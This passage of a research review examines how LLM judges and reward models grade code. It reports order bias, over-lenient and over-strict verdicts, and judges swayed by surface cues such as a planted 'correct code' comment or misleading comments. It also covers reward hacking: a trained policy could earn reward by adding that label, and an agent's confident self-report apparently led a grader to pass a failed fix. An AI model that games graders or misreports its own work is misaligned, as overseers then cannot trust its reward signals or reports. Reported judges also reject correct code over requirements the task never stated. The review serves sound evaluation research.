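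When judges compared two programs side by side, their accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first in code generation and second in code repair. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Averaging over both orders hides this bias in the accuracy figures, but the bias still affects best-of-N selection. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on code generation, yet when choosing among Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, they succeeded in 30% and 37% of best-of-N cases respectively. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes the gap to AceReason's sensitivity to order.

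The paper also reports a significant decline when comments were removed from the programs, although the judges' average fell by only one point, from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained a point. Giving the judges the whole answer, including any explanation around the code, raised the average to 71.4%. The version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, also tested renamed variables and misleading comments, and found that all the judges were sensitive to such changes. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2026) likewise reports that six kinds of planted bias pushed judges' scores both up and down.

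### Judges that accept almost everything

Measuring whether a judge is too lenient or too strict requires separate verdicts on single answers, because a judge comparing two programs has to pick one however lenient or strict it is. Two studies of single-answer verdicts reach opposite conclusions.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found that LLM judges were lenient when assessing feedback on buggy code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs from high-school classes, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. All the programs were broken, and the judges did not have to say whether a program worked. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition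 rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the lowest for valid feedback, 83.8%.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept most invalid feedback. Suppose 80% of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback. The judge is right 82% of the time, but it accepts 92% of the feedback, which overstates the valid share by 12 points.

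AICET reports that a majority vote among the fourteen judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges object, reduced it to 2.8%. Most judges miss most invalid feedback, so a majority seldom objects. If each judge independently flagged 25% of invalid feedback, a majority vote would reject only 1% of it, while the veto would reject 48%. If each judge also wrongly flagged 4% of valid feedback, the veto would reject only about 0.2% of it. The veto was also less affected by the roughly 10% of verdicts that were missing or malformed.

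The study's most accurate method, which cut the largest error to 1.2%, estimates each judge's bias and corrects for it. The principle for a single judge is the same as in the reward correction by Cai and colleagues described earlier. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all feedback, $a$ of the valid feedback and $b$ of the invalid feedback, the valid share is

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

In the example, $(0.918 - 0.75)/(0.96 - 0.75)$ recovers the true 80%. Because the divisor is only 0.21, an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes nearly five points in $p$, so the method needs good estimates of all three numbers. Calibration took about 200 hours of human annotation. The correction estimates only the overall share of valid feedback and can't identify which answers are wrong, so it wouldn't help to choose the best of N programs.

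### Judges that reject too much

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge actual programs against written requirements. They used more than 700 short tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of Python exercises) and QuixBugs (algorithms with known defects), each with one correct and one buggy program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval, the shortest and longest prompts gave these error rates:

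| Judge | False acceptance, verdict only | False rejection, verdict only | False acceptance, longest prompt | False rejection, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |

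On MBPP, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second set of results for the longest prompt on HumanEval gives Claude a false rejection rate of 46.0% instead of 36.0%. In that second set, four of the five models still rejected more correct programs than with the verdict-only prompt, but Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected slightly fewer (25.0%, compared with 25.6%).

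The longest prompt also made most of the judges worse at telling correct programs from broken ones. For GPT-4o, Youden's index $J$ fell from 0.71 to 0.27. It fell for Claude, Mistral and Llama in both sets of results, but for Gemini only in the first. If the errors were random, the earlier theory would predict that a lower $J$ slows training, even with a judge like GPT-4o that accepted no broken programs.

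Jin and Chen's results are compatible with the finding that reasoning models judge better, because their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, whereas a reasoning model analyses the code before it decides. Two of the three steps in the longest prompt applied only if the answer was no, which may have made the models more likely to find a fault.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that LLM judges gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14% relied on requirements that the task didn't contain, 13% on nonexistent boundary errors, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, which was also used to check for contradictions, flagged 61 in its own answers, and in 93% of these it had rejected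 a program while describing it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did the opposite, accepting a program while listing defects in it.

When a judge rejected a program and supplied a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests and overturned the rejection if the original passed. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Much of this drop was guaranteed because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct programs were supposed to pass.

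### Why the two studies disagree

Both results could come from a tendency to readily judge code faulty, which would lead a model to endorse a mistaken complaint about a student's program and to reject a correct program. Neither study tested this explanation, but it means that a model's agreement with feedback is not evidence that it is lenient toward code.

Judges can also be lenient toward code. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several small models judged solutions to LiveCodeBench problems without a reference answer, and hidden tests determined which solutions were broken. The solutions came from a policy that had not yet been trained against a judge, and each of three runs had about 70 broken ones.

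| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict prompt | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced prompt | 92% | 3% |

The two Llama rows are the strongest evidence that the prompt can determine whether a grader mostly accepts broken programs or mostly rejects correct ones. The model rejected nearly everything with one wording and accepted nearly everything with another. It could barely tell correct programs from broken ones with either wording, since $J$ never exceeded 0.10.

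When all of the other three judges had to approve a program, 16% of the broken programs still passed. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 7% would have passed, so the judges tended to miss the same faults. Giving more judges a veto therefore helps only to the extent that they catch bugs the others miss.

The source of the bugs probably also affects how often judges catch them. Jin and Chen's buggy programs are mostly altered versions of short reference solutions, whereas the LiveCodeBench programs are a model's own failed attempts at harder problems. A failed attempt may follow a consistent but mistaken idea, and a judge could be more likely to accept that than an isolated error in familiar code. No experiment here tested the same judge on both kinds of bug with the same prompt, so this is a guess.

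Some of the false rejections may be defensible. All five models that Jin and Chen tested rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval when they gave only a verdict. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may implement only one of several reasonable readings of a task, in which case a judge that prefers another reading is marked wrong.

Error rates also differ between models. With the verdict-only prompt on MBPP, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 34.7% of correct programs and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 74.7%. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, concludes from earlier studies that verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

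The same model can even be strict or lenient depending on how it checks programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models either judge a solution by reading it or write a test suite for it. The test suites caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Most of these false rejections came from suites that failed even the reference solution. Among the other suites, the false rejection rate was at most 5%. When the models judged by reading, their F1 scores were 0.74 to 0.90. F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that are accepted, so it doesn't show which error is more common. It also favours lenient judges, since one that accepts every program scores 0.67 if half of them are correct.

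A developer therefore can't look up whether LLM judges in general are too lenient or too strict. They have to measure both error rates for the judge they plan to use, with the prompt they plan to use, on the kind of code it will grade.

### The bugs that judges miss

*CodeJudgeBench* doesn't break down its results by type of bug. It also counts a program that fails one test the same as one that fails them all, so it gives no separate accuracy for near-miss programs. The best breakdown of missed faults comes from a related task. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) had 14 models decide, without first writing out their reasoning, whether a program had a stated property, such as always terminating. Every model recognised more than 84% of the cases where the property held, but four missed more than half of the violations.

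Another LLM sorted the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44%, the model did not check the edge case that triggers the fault, such as two intervals that only touch in the earlier merging example. In 27%, the model found the bug but dismissed it, for instance on the grounds that such an input wouldn't matter. Another 19% involved faulty reasoning. In 8%, the model mixed up claims about some inputs with claims about all inputs, mostly in questions about whether a program stops. These shares are approximate because an LLM assigned the causes.

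A judge can correctly reject a broken program but misidentify the bug. Jin and Chen found that when GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy programs under the longest prompt, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug 59% of the time on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP. Across all models, explanations gave the correct type for 81% of bugs where logic was missing, but for only about half of those with a wrong operator, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal".

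One example is a function that should count the digits of a number, but its loop runs until the number becomes 12 instead of 0. The judge rejected it, correctly noting that 12345 shrinks to 12 before the loop has counted every digit. The judge also claimed that the loop stops too early for 11223305, but if the loop removes one digit at a time, that number never becomes 12 and the program would run forever. The judge still received credit for identifying the symptom correctly, and the only error marked against it was describing a wrong value as missing logic.

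Programs can also fail by being too slow, which is common in contests with time limits. Jin and Chen's six bug types don't include slowness, so it is unclear how often judges miss it.

### Rare errors and newer judges

Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest judge with results in these studies. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, it recognised 98.3% of the cases where a property held and 92.0% of the violations, so the much weaker results for older models may not apply to it. None of the studies includes results for a judge released since July 2026.

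Even a very good score on ordinary programs would be weak evidence of how well a judge handles programs that a policy has optimised against it. Suppose 1% of the broken programs in the code-generation part of *CodeJudgeBench* had a feature that always made the judge prefer them. They would appear in about 21 of the 2,103 pairs and could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, far less than the effect of answer order on some judges. Yet in the earlier best-of-N example, overrated programs about this rare spoiled most draws of 100.

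GPT-4o accepted none of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs under the longest prompt, but its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. On problems that the policy solves 5% of the time, a judge with that rate would accept more broken programs than correct ones if it also rejected 73% of correct programs. *CodeJudgeBench* leaves out problems for which no correct solution was found. On those problems, every program that a judge accepts is broken, and a policy in training has no correct program to learn from.

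## What happens when only the appearance of the code changes

When a judge accepts a broken program, its verdict doesn't show whether it overlooked the bug or whether tidy code and a confident comment misled it. Researchers can test for the second cause by changing the program's appearance but not its behaviour, then asking for another verdict. A judge that considered only behaviour would give the same verdict both times, so any consistent difference must come from the change in appearance.

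### Six changes to 2,000 programs

Moon et al. ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took 200 beginner-level AtCoder problems in each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they picked, at random, one correct solution and one that AtCoder had rejected for giving a wrong answer. People had written all 2,000 programs. Moon et al. deleted the existing comments and then made six changes, one at a time:

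- They put the comment "correct code" at the top.
- They added a comment that credited the program to an expert and, in most versions, guaranteed that it was right.
- They added a comment that credited it to a beginner and warned of mistakes.
- They replaced every variable name with 24 random letters.
- They had a language model insert two or three comments that misdescribed what the code does.
- They inserted a working function from another solution, which the program never called.

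To apply the first change to the broken merging function from the start, remove its own comments and add a single line:

```python
# correct code
def merge(intervals):
    merged_intervals = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged_intervals and start < merged_intervals[-1][1]:
            merged_intervals[-1][1] = max(merged_intervals[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged_intervals.append([start, end])
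    return merged_intervals
```

The function leaves [1,2] and [2,3] separate with or without the comment on the first line. GPT-4o accepted 37% of the broken Python programs without this comment and 49% with it.

The six judges analysed each program in writing before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. The first row below shows the percentage of unaltered programs they accepted, and the other rows show the change in that share, in percentage points, after each alteration. The figures are simple averages of the published results over the five languages.

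| Change | Correct programs, six judges | Broken programs, six judges | Correct programs, GPT-4o | Broken programs, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (share accepted) | 58.2% | 22.8% | 86.5% | 40.5% |
| "Correct code" | +17.0 | +15.5 | +6.3 | +11.0 |
| Expert author | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Random long names | +1.7 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.5 |
| Beginner author | −6.7 | −4.4 | −5.2 | −6.3 |
| Misleading description | −21.2 | −9.5 | −24.5 | −17.2 |
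| Unused function | −1.4 | +1.4 | −4.3 | −1.0 |

The two-word comment had by far the largest effect on broken programs. The expert comments had almost no effect on average, although they contained a similar but longer assurance. They raised acceptance in most tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but often lowered it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B.

Averaged over the six judges, adding the comment "correct code" raised acceptance rates for correct and broken programs by similar amounts, so the judges became more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart. The comment does more harm when only some of the candidates carry it. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 28% of broken Python programs with the comment but only 12% of correct ones without it, and it also favoured the labelled broken programs in the other four languages. CodeLlama-34B, a code-specialised model that Moon et al.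 tested only on Python, accepted 98% of broken programs with the comment and 88% of correct ones without it. The four commercial judges still accepted correct programs without the comment more often than broken ones with it.

A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts would earn more reward by adding the comment to every program it writes. Once every program has the comment, the comment no longer gives broken programs an advantage over correct ones. It would probably do less damage than the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, because those words guaranteed a reward.

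### False comments and false rejections

The largest drop that Moon et al. highlight for GPT-4o is in how often it accepted correct programs. When correct Java programs had misleading descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of them instead of 86.5%, a drop of 26.7 points. Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance rate for correct Go programs fell even further, by about 31 points. GPT-4o's false acceptances rose most, by 12.3 points, when the phrase "correct code" was added to incorrect Java or JavaScript programs.

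A misleading comment might describe the correct merging function as keeping touching intervals apart. In one case that Moon et al. examined, the judge believed a false comment and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. The same mistake makes a judge reject more broken programs, so GPT-4o's accuracy on broken code improved by 17 points. A human reviewer could reasonably object to a false comment too, but the judge was asked only whether the code did its task.

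Comments that praised the code misled the judges in a different way than random names did. In the examples with a "correct code" comment or a comment attributing the code to an expert, the judge's written analysis was sound, but its verdict contradicted that analysis. In the examples with random names, the analysis was wrong. These are selected examples, and Moon et al. don't report how common each pattern was.

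### Longer names and unused code

Random names raised acceptance even though they make a program harder for people to follow. When Moon et al. tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, one-letter names made the judge stricter, names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length up to 48 letters. They suggest that the judge associated long names with sophistication. The names' lack of meaning, which could hide the mistake, cannot explain the effect of length, because a random two-letter name means as little as a random 48-letter one.

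Unused functions also had a stronger effect when there were more of them. Adding one function did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction across the judges. But when Moon et al. added eight to each Python program, Gemini accepted 53% of the broken programs, up from 37%, and 89% of the correct ones, up from 80%. The additions made the programs five to six times as long. They also increased the share of sound code, because each added function came from a correct solution, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of length.

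### Model size and written tests

Moon et al. conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. Misleading descriptions shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 for Llama-3.1-70B and 11.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller models shifted less partly because they had less accuracy to lose. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 12% of correct Python programs, so it could lose at most 12 points on them. It lost 10, or five-sixths of its initial accuracy on those programs.

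With "correct code", the larger model in each pair was slightly less affected. Accuracy shifted by 8.7 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 and 29 points for the two Llama models. The difference between model families was much greater than the difference between sizes.

Moon et al. also tried to make Gemini 2.0 Flash more careful by having it write at least three test cases and work through the Python programs on those inputs. This roughly halved the average effect of the six changes on broken programs, from 8.4 points to 4.1. The increase in false acceptances caused by the "correct code" comment fell from 11.7 points to 6.7. On correct programs, the effect of that comment barely changed, but the effect of misleading descriptions fell from 10.8 points to 3.3.

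The gain came with a large drop in the share of unaltered correct programs Gemini accepted, from 80% to 64%. Gemini also predicted each program's output by reading the code and its comments instead of running the tests, so the comments could still influence the prediction.

### Notes about the answers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard left the code in the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs unchanged and added a note to the judge's prompt describing the two answers. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft. Others described the first as confident in tone, in line with an expert handbook, or longer and more detailed. All but one of the notes in the suite made claims about the answers that the judge could not verify or that did not concern correctness.

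The notes always singled out the first answer, so the researchers tested two small judges with the correct answer in each position to distinguish better judgment from a bias towards the first answer. The table gives their accuracy on code generation. The researchers tested an unspecified GPT model only with the correct answer first, because of cost.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second | GPT, correct first |
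|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 8% | 76% | 67% | 89% |
| Refined revision | 87% | 17% | 77% | 65% | 89% |
| Follows expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 72% | 72% | 84% |
| Longer and more detailed | 30% | 72% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

With the note on tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether that answer was correct or broken. In one hard pair, the note raised the model's probability for the correct first answer from 0.012 to 0.707.

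The effect on Qwen3-4B was milder, but this model gave a usable verdict on only 49% of the code-generation comparisons, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest. GPT gained nine points from the notes on tone and refinement. Without results for the reversed order, this gain could equally be a real improvement or a preference for whichever answer had the flattering note, which the two Qwen models showed.

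All three judges became less likely to choose an answer when the note described it as longer and more detailed. Moon et al. found the opposite effect with added code. Telling a judge that an answer is long evidently differs from making it long, so neither result supports a general rule about length.

Notes can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-Coder-3B twice on the code-generation pairs without a note, it gave the same verdict both times on 59% of them. With the note on tone, that figure rose to 86%, because the model chose the first answer nearly every time.

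The GPT judge agreed with itself on 85% of these pairs without a note, so even a fairly stable judge changes some verdicts when the input stays the same. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote programs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had correctly accepted, without altering what the programs did. The better judge then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation, especially since the experiment started only from correct verdicts. Even so, the result shows that a correct verdict on one version of a program is weak evidence that the judge understood it.

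### An agent's account of its own work

A policy that submits only code cannot write the notes used in *Bias in the Loop*. A coding agent comes closer to doing so, because its grader may read the agent's running commentary as well as its patch (the agent's change to the project).

*R2E-Gym* (2025), a paper introducing a training environment for coding agents, tested how much an agent's commentary affects the model that grades its work. The grader has 14 billion parameters and is trained to answer YES or NO to whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers trained one version on the whole attempt, one on the attempt without the agent's thoughts, and one on the patch alone. Every version chose one of 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems.

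| What the grader read | Accuracy | Problems solved by its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record of the attempt | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

*R2E-Gym* concludes that the grader relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. The accuracy results seem to support this, since leaving out the thoughts removed 3.0 of the 3.8 points that the full record added. But for choosing the best attempt, leaving them out removed only 1.4 of 5.2 points. Most of that benefit must come from the agent's actions and their results, such as command output, which can be good evidence about whether a patch works. The thoughts also made the grader better on average, so using them was not a mistake in itself.

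An agent's confident claims about its work can still mislead the grader in particular cases. The grader answered YES to a failed fix for SymPy, a mathematics library. The two passages that received the most attention (the weight that the network assigns to each part of its input) were both written by the agent. One was a checklist in which the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases, and the other began with a claim that the fix worked. This suggests that the claims influenced the verdict, but high attention doesn't prove it. To establish that, the researchers would have had to replace the confident passages with neutral ones, keep the patch the same, and run the grader again.

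### A company that found no effect from comments

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, made that kind of replacement in patches and found almost no effect. The company was testing its own judge, and its report, *The effort halo*, doesn't name the two judge models it used. One model studies the project and writes a weighted checklist of requirements. Another scores each patch against the checklist from 0 to 1, without being told which model wrote the patch.

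The company altered the comments in patches that had failed their tests and confirmed that the executable code stayed the same. The average score changed by −0.009 with neutral comments, by +0.003 with comments arguing that the patch was correct, and by −0.006 with the original comments removed. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

Faros AI added about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five professional comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. Scores fell by 0.05 in Python, 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript, and 0.03 in Go. Most of the loss came from checklist items about staying within the scope of the task.

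The same report nevertheless describes a stable preference for certain coding styles. Seven models attempted 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and Faros AI compared the judge's average scores for each model's patches that passed none of the tests. A model that solved only 16% of the tasks had the highest average, 0.86, while one that solved 33% scored lower. The company found that the judge tended to overrate models whose code had more comments, logging and error handling. Since adding these features didn't raise scores, it inferred that the judge was responding to the code's overall structure.

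That inference rests on ruling out other explanations, and some remain. Patches that pass no tests can differ in how close they are to working. Some may be correct, because OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Faros AI checked for one part of this problem on the older SWE-bench Verified and found that mechanical faults, such as a broken import, accounted for only about 1% of the high-scoring failures.

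Faros AI's strongest evidence comes from comparing patches by the same model in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches scored an average of 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent. The company says this comparison holds the model's capability constant, but a harness affects how well a model solves problems as well as how its code looks, so the gap may partly reflect some failed patches being closer to correct than others.

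Such a preference, if it exists, matters most for ranking models. Faros AI estimates that its judge can reliably separate two models only if their average scores differ by about 0.07, which corresponds to ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and it now treats smaller differences as ties. Faros AI reports that the preference has much less influence on the choice among patches for a single task.

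### Why comments mattered in one experiment and not the other

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Comments that argue for a patch are most like the expert comments in the experiment by Moon et al., which also had almost no average effect. A bare label such as "correct code" did have a large effect in that experiment, but Faros AI's report doesn't mention labels of this kind. A judge might take such a label as information from whoever prepared the data, and a longer boast as the programmer's opinion, but neither experiment tested this.

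The judging methods also differ. Moon et al. asked for one verdict on a short program. A checklist makes the judge check specific requirements, and a general claim that the code works doesn't satisfy any of them. A checklist can also penalise unnecessary additions, which would explain why Faros AI's extra logging lowered scores while unused functions made Gemini more lenient.

Newer judges may also be harder to fool. All the judges in the experiment by Moon et al. date from early 2025 or before, but Faros AI doesn't name its models, so it is unclear whether age made the difference. Misleading comments still affected every judge in the peer-reviewed version of *CodeJudgeBench*, which includes several reasoning models. On the related task of finding security flaws, *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites a study of eight models by Thornton in which comments arguing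 that code was safe had no significant overall effect, although they caused 28 individual misses.

A direct test would use the same judge throughout and either score the programs from Moon et al. with a checklist or add "correct code" to Faros AI's patches. Until someone runs it, the peer-reviewed evidence shows that surface features can cause wrong verdicts, and Faros AI's report gives reason to doubt that they affect every judge.

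### How often such code arises without prompting

Experiments with planted changes measure how a judge reacts to a feature, but not how often a policy would write it. Few programmers would choose names of 24 random letters, and Moon et al. removed comments that people had written. Faros AI found logging in about 3% of real failed patches and error handling in about 10%.

Misleading cues also occur when no one plants them. The SymPy agent wrote its confident summary without being told to mislead the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that praised a software package's idiomatic style and conventional names and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 out of 5. We can't tell from one case whether the style caused the high score or how common such cases are.

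Training can make a rare feature common, so even a reliable count would not settle how much a feature matters. Suppose 1% of a policy's broken Python programs carry the comment "correct code", and a developer trains the policy on GPT-4o's verdicts, with each program's reward equal to the average acceptance rate for its kind. Under the earlier formula with a β of 0.02, training multiplies the odds that a broken program carries the comment by about 420, raising the share that do from 1% to about 81%.

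## Accuracy on correctness compared with accuracy on style

How accurately a grader judges style is a separate question from how much style sways its judgement of correctness. If a comment or a longer variable name can change a grader's verdict, that doesn't show that the grader is better at recognising good style than working code. In the merging example from the start, the broken function has clearer names than the correct one, so a grader should prefer it when judging readability but not when judging correctness. A grader could recognise readable code very well and still ignore readability when it judges correctness.

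### Scores on the two criteria

Paul and colleagues measured accuracy on both correctness and style. Their benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, contains 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. One program in each pair is better by one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. About 4,800 pairs test correctness and 1,500 test readability.

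They tested 45 existing graders, most of them learned reward models. They also tested Themis-RM, a family of six reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, which they had trained on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five criteria. The table gives the share of pairs in which each grader scored the better program higher. The last two columns cover only pairs from GitHub.

| Grader | Correctness, all pairs | Readability, all pairs | Correctness, GitHub pairs | Readability, GitHub pairs |
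|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 65.8% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 90.2% |

All 45 existing graders were more accurate on correctness than on readability, often by more than ten points. Taken at face value, these results contradict the assumption that reward models are best at judging style.

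### Why the correctness pairs may be easier

The two criteria are tested on different programs. In the GitHub columns, where the pairs for both come from the same source, the lead on correctness mostly disappears. Correctness and readability scores differ by less than three points for 36 of the 45 existing graders, and 31 of the 45 did better on readability.

Nearly all the readability pairs come from GitHub. Paul and colleagues searched for changes whose descriptions contained terms such as "refactor" or "dead code", and trained a classifier to find more. They kept single-file changes that active projects had accepted and that several language models agreed improved readability. The version after the change counts as the better one.

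Only about one in six correctness pairs comes from GitHub. Most of the others are contest submissions or short exercises from HumanEvalPack, a collection in which people inserted the bugs by hand. Athene-RM-70B picked the correct program in 98.9% of the HumanEvalPack pairs. Paul and colleagues consider this collection too easy to be informative.

The GitHub pairs also give an imperfect comparison. Their correctness labels again rest on agreement between language models, with no tests to support them. Those models saw which version was newer and read the programmer's description of the change, so they may have agreed too readily. Another model then wrote a task description for each pair, under instructions to make an experienced developer equally likely to write either version. That makes sense for readability pairs, but for a bug fix it can remove the requirement that the older version violates.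 If a task description doesn't mention touching intervals, for example, neither merging function is clearly wrong. The GitHub scores may therefore understate how well graders judge correctness.

Near-miss programs, which appear in 37 of the benchmark's pairs, are also hard for most graders to judge. Athene-RM-70B chose correctly in 21 of these pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in 14, but with so few pairs, neither result differs reliably from guessing. Themis-RM-32B got 33 right. Thirty of the 45 existing graders were right less than half the time, and UltraRM-13b got only 6 right, which is too few to be chance. The set includes both human-written and model-written programs. If the broken ones are mostly model-written, a preference for the way models write could explain such low scores, but Paul and colleagues don't break the results down by origin.

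A training experiment also suggests the two sets of pairs differ in difficulty. Paul and colleagues trained a version of Themis-RM-8B on data whose code preferences all concerned readability. It chose the more readable program 71% of the time and the correct program 77% of the time, even though those preferences could teach it about correctness only where readable code also happened to be correct. The underlying language model already contained a good deal of knowledge about code, which may explain part of the result.

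The readability labels also have a weakness. Besides the GitHub changes that language models approved, the benchmark has 128 Python pairs in which a static analyser, a tool that checks code against fixed rules without running it, confirmed the improvement. On these pairs, Themis-RM-32B scored 59%, Athene-RM-70B scored 54%, and AceCodeRM-32B scored 30%. Themis-RM scored 90% on the other readability pairs, but its training data included older GitHub changes selected by the same procedure, so its high score may partly reflect having learned what that procedure selects.

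These results count against the claim that reward models understand readability better than correctness, because even on the GitHub pairs, no existing grader was six or more points more accurate on readability than on correctness. They don't establish that reward models understand correctness better.

### Telling the grader which criterion to use

Most reward models give one overall score, so they can't score style separately. Their readability accuracy shows only whether that score tends to be higher for the more readable program. Themis-RM also accepts a written instruction that names the criterion. During its training, most pairs came with an instruction for one criterion, 20% with a list of all the criteria, and 15% with no instruction.

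Themis-RM-8B scored 91.8% on correctness and 86.1% on readability when given only the relevant criterion, and 90.9% and 82.5% when given all the criteria. Naming only the relevant criterion therefore helped more on readability, where a general notion of good code is a poorer guide, but the gain there was still only 3.6 points.

Some of the 45 graders write their assessments as text, as LLM judges do. One of them, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM, scored 79% on correctness and 57% on readability, and on GitHub pairs it scored 57% and 58%. This matches the pattern of the ordinary reward models. Another, R3-Qwen3-14B, scored 57% on correctness and only 25% on readability. Its readability result may be so low because written scores are coarse. A grader that often gives both programs the same mark can fall far below 50% if ties count as mistakes. All these models were trained specifically as graders,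 so a general-purpose LLM judge could show a different pattern across correctness and readability.

### Programs altered to mislead

Paul and colleagues measured how much a program's appearance affects graders' verdicts on correctness, using pairs of correct and broken programs that Venkatkrishna and colleagues had altered to mislead graders. In a separate experiment, they collected 40 unaltered solutions per contest problem from several language models, ran them against tests, and calculated the correlation between each grader's ranking and the test results. A correlation of 0 means the ranking carries no information about correctness. The ranges in the table cover C++, Java and Python.

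| Grader | Accuracy on readability | Accuracy on altered pairs | Rank correlation, unaltered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 75.5% | 52–54% | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 57–58% | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 46.4% | 62–65% | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 73.4% | 72–75% | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 78.8% | 50–53% | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 86.1% | 72–75% | 0.44 |
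| Themis-RM-32B | 87.6% | 81–83% | 0.50 to 0.54 |

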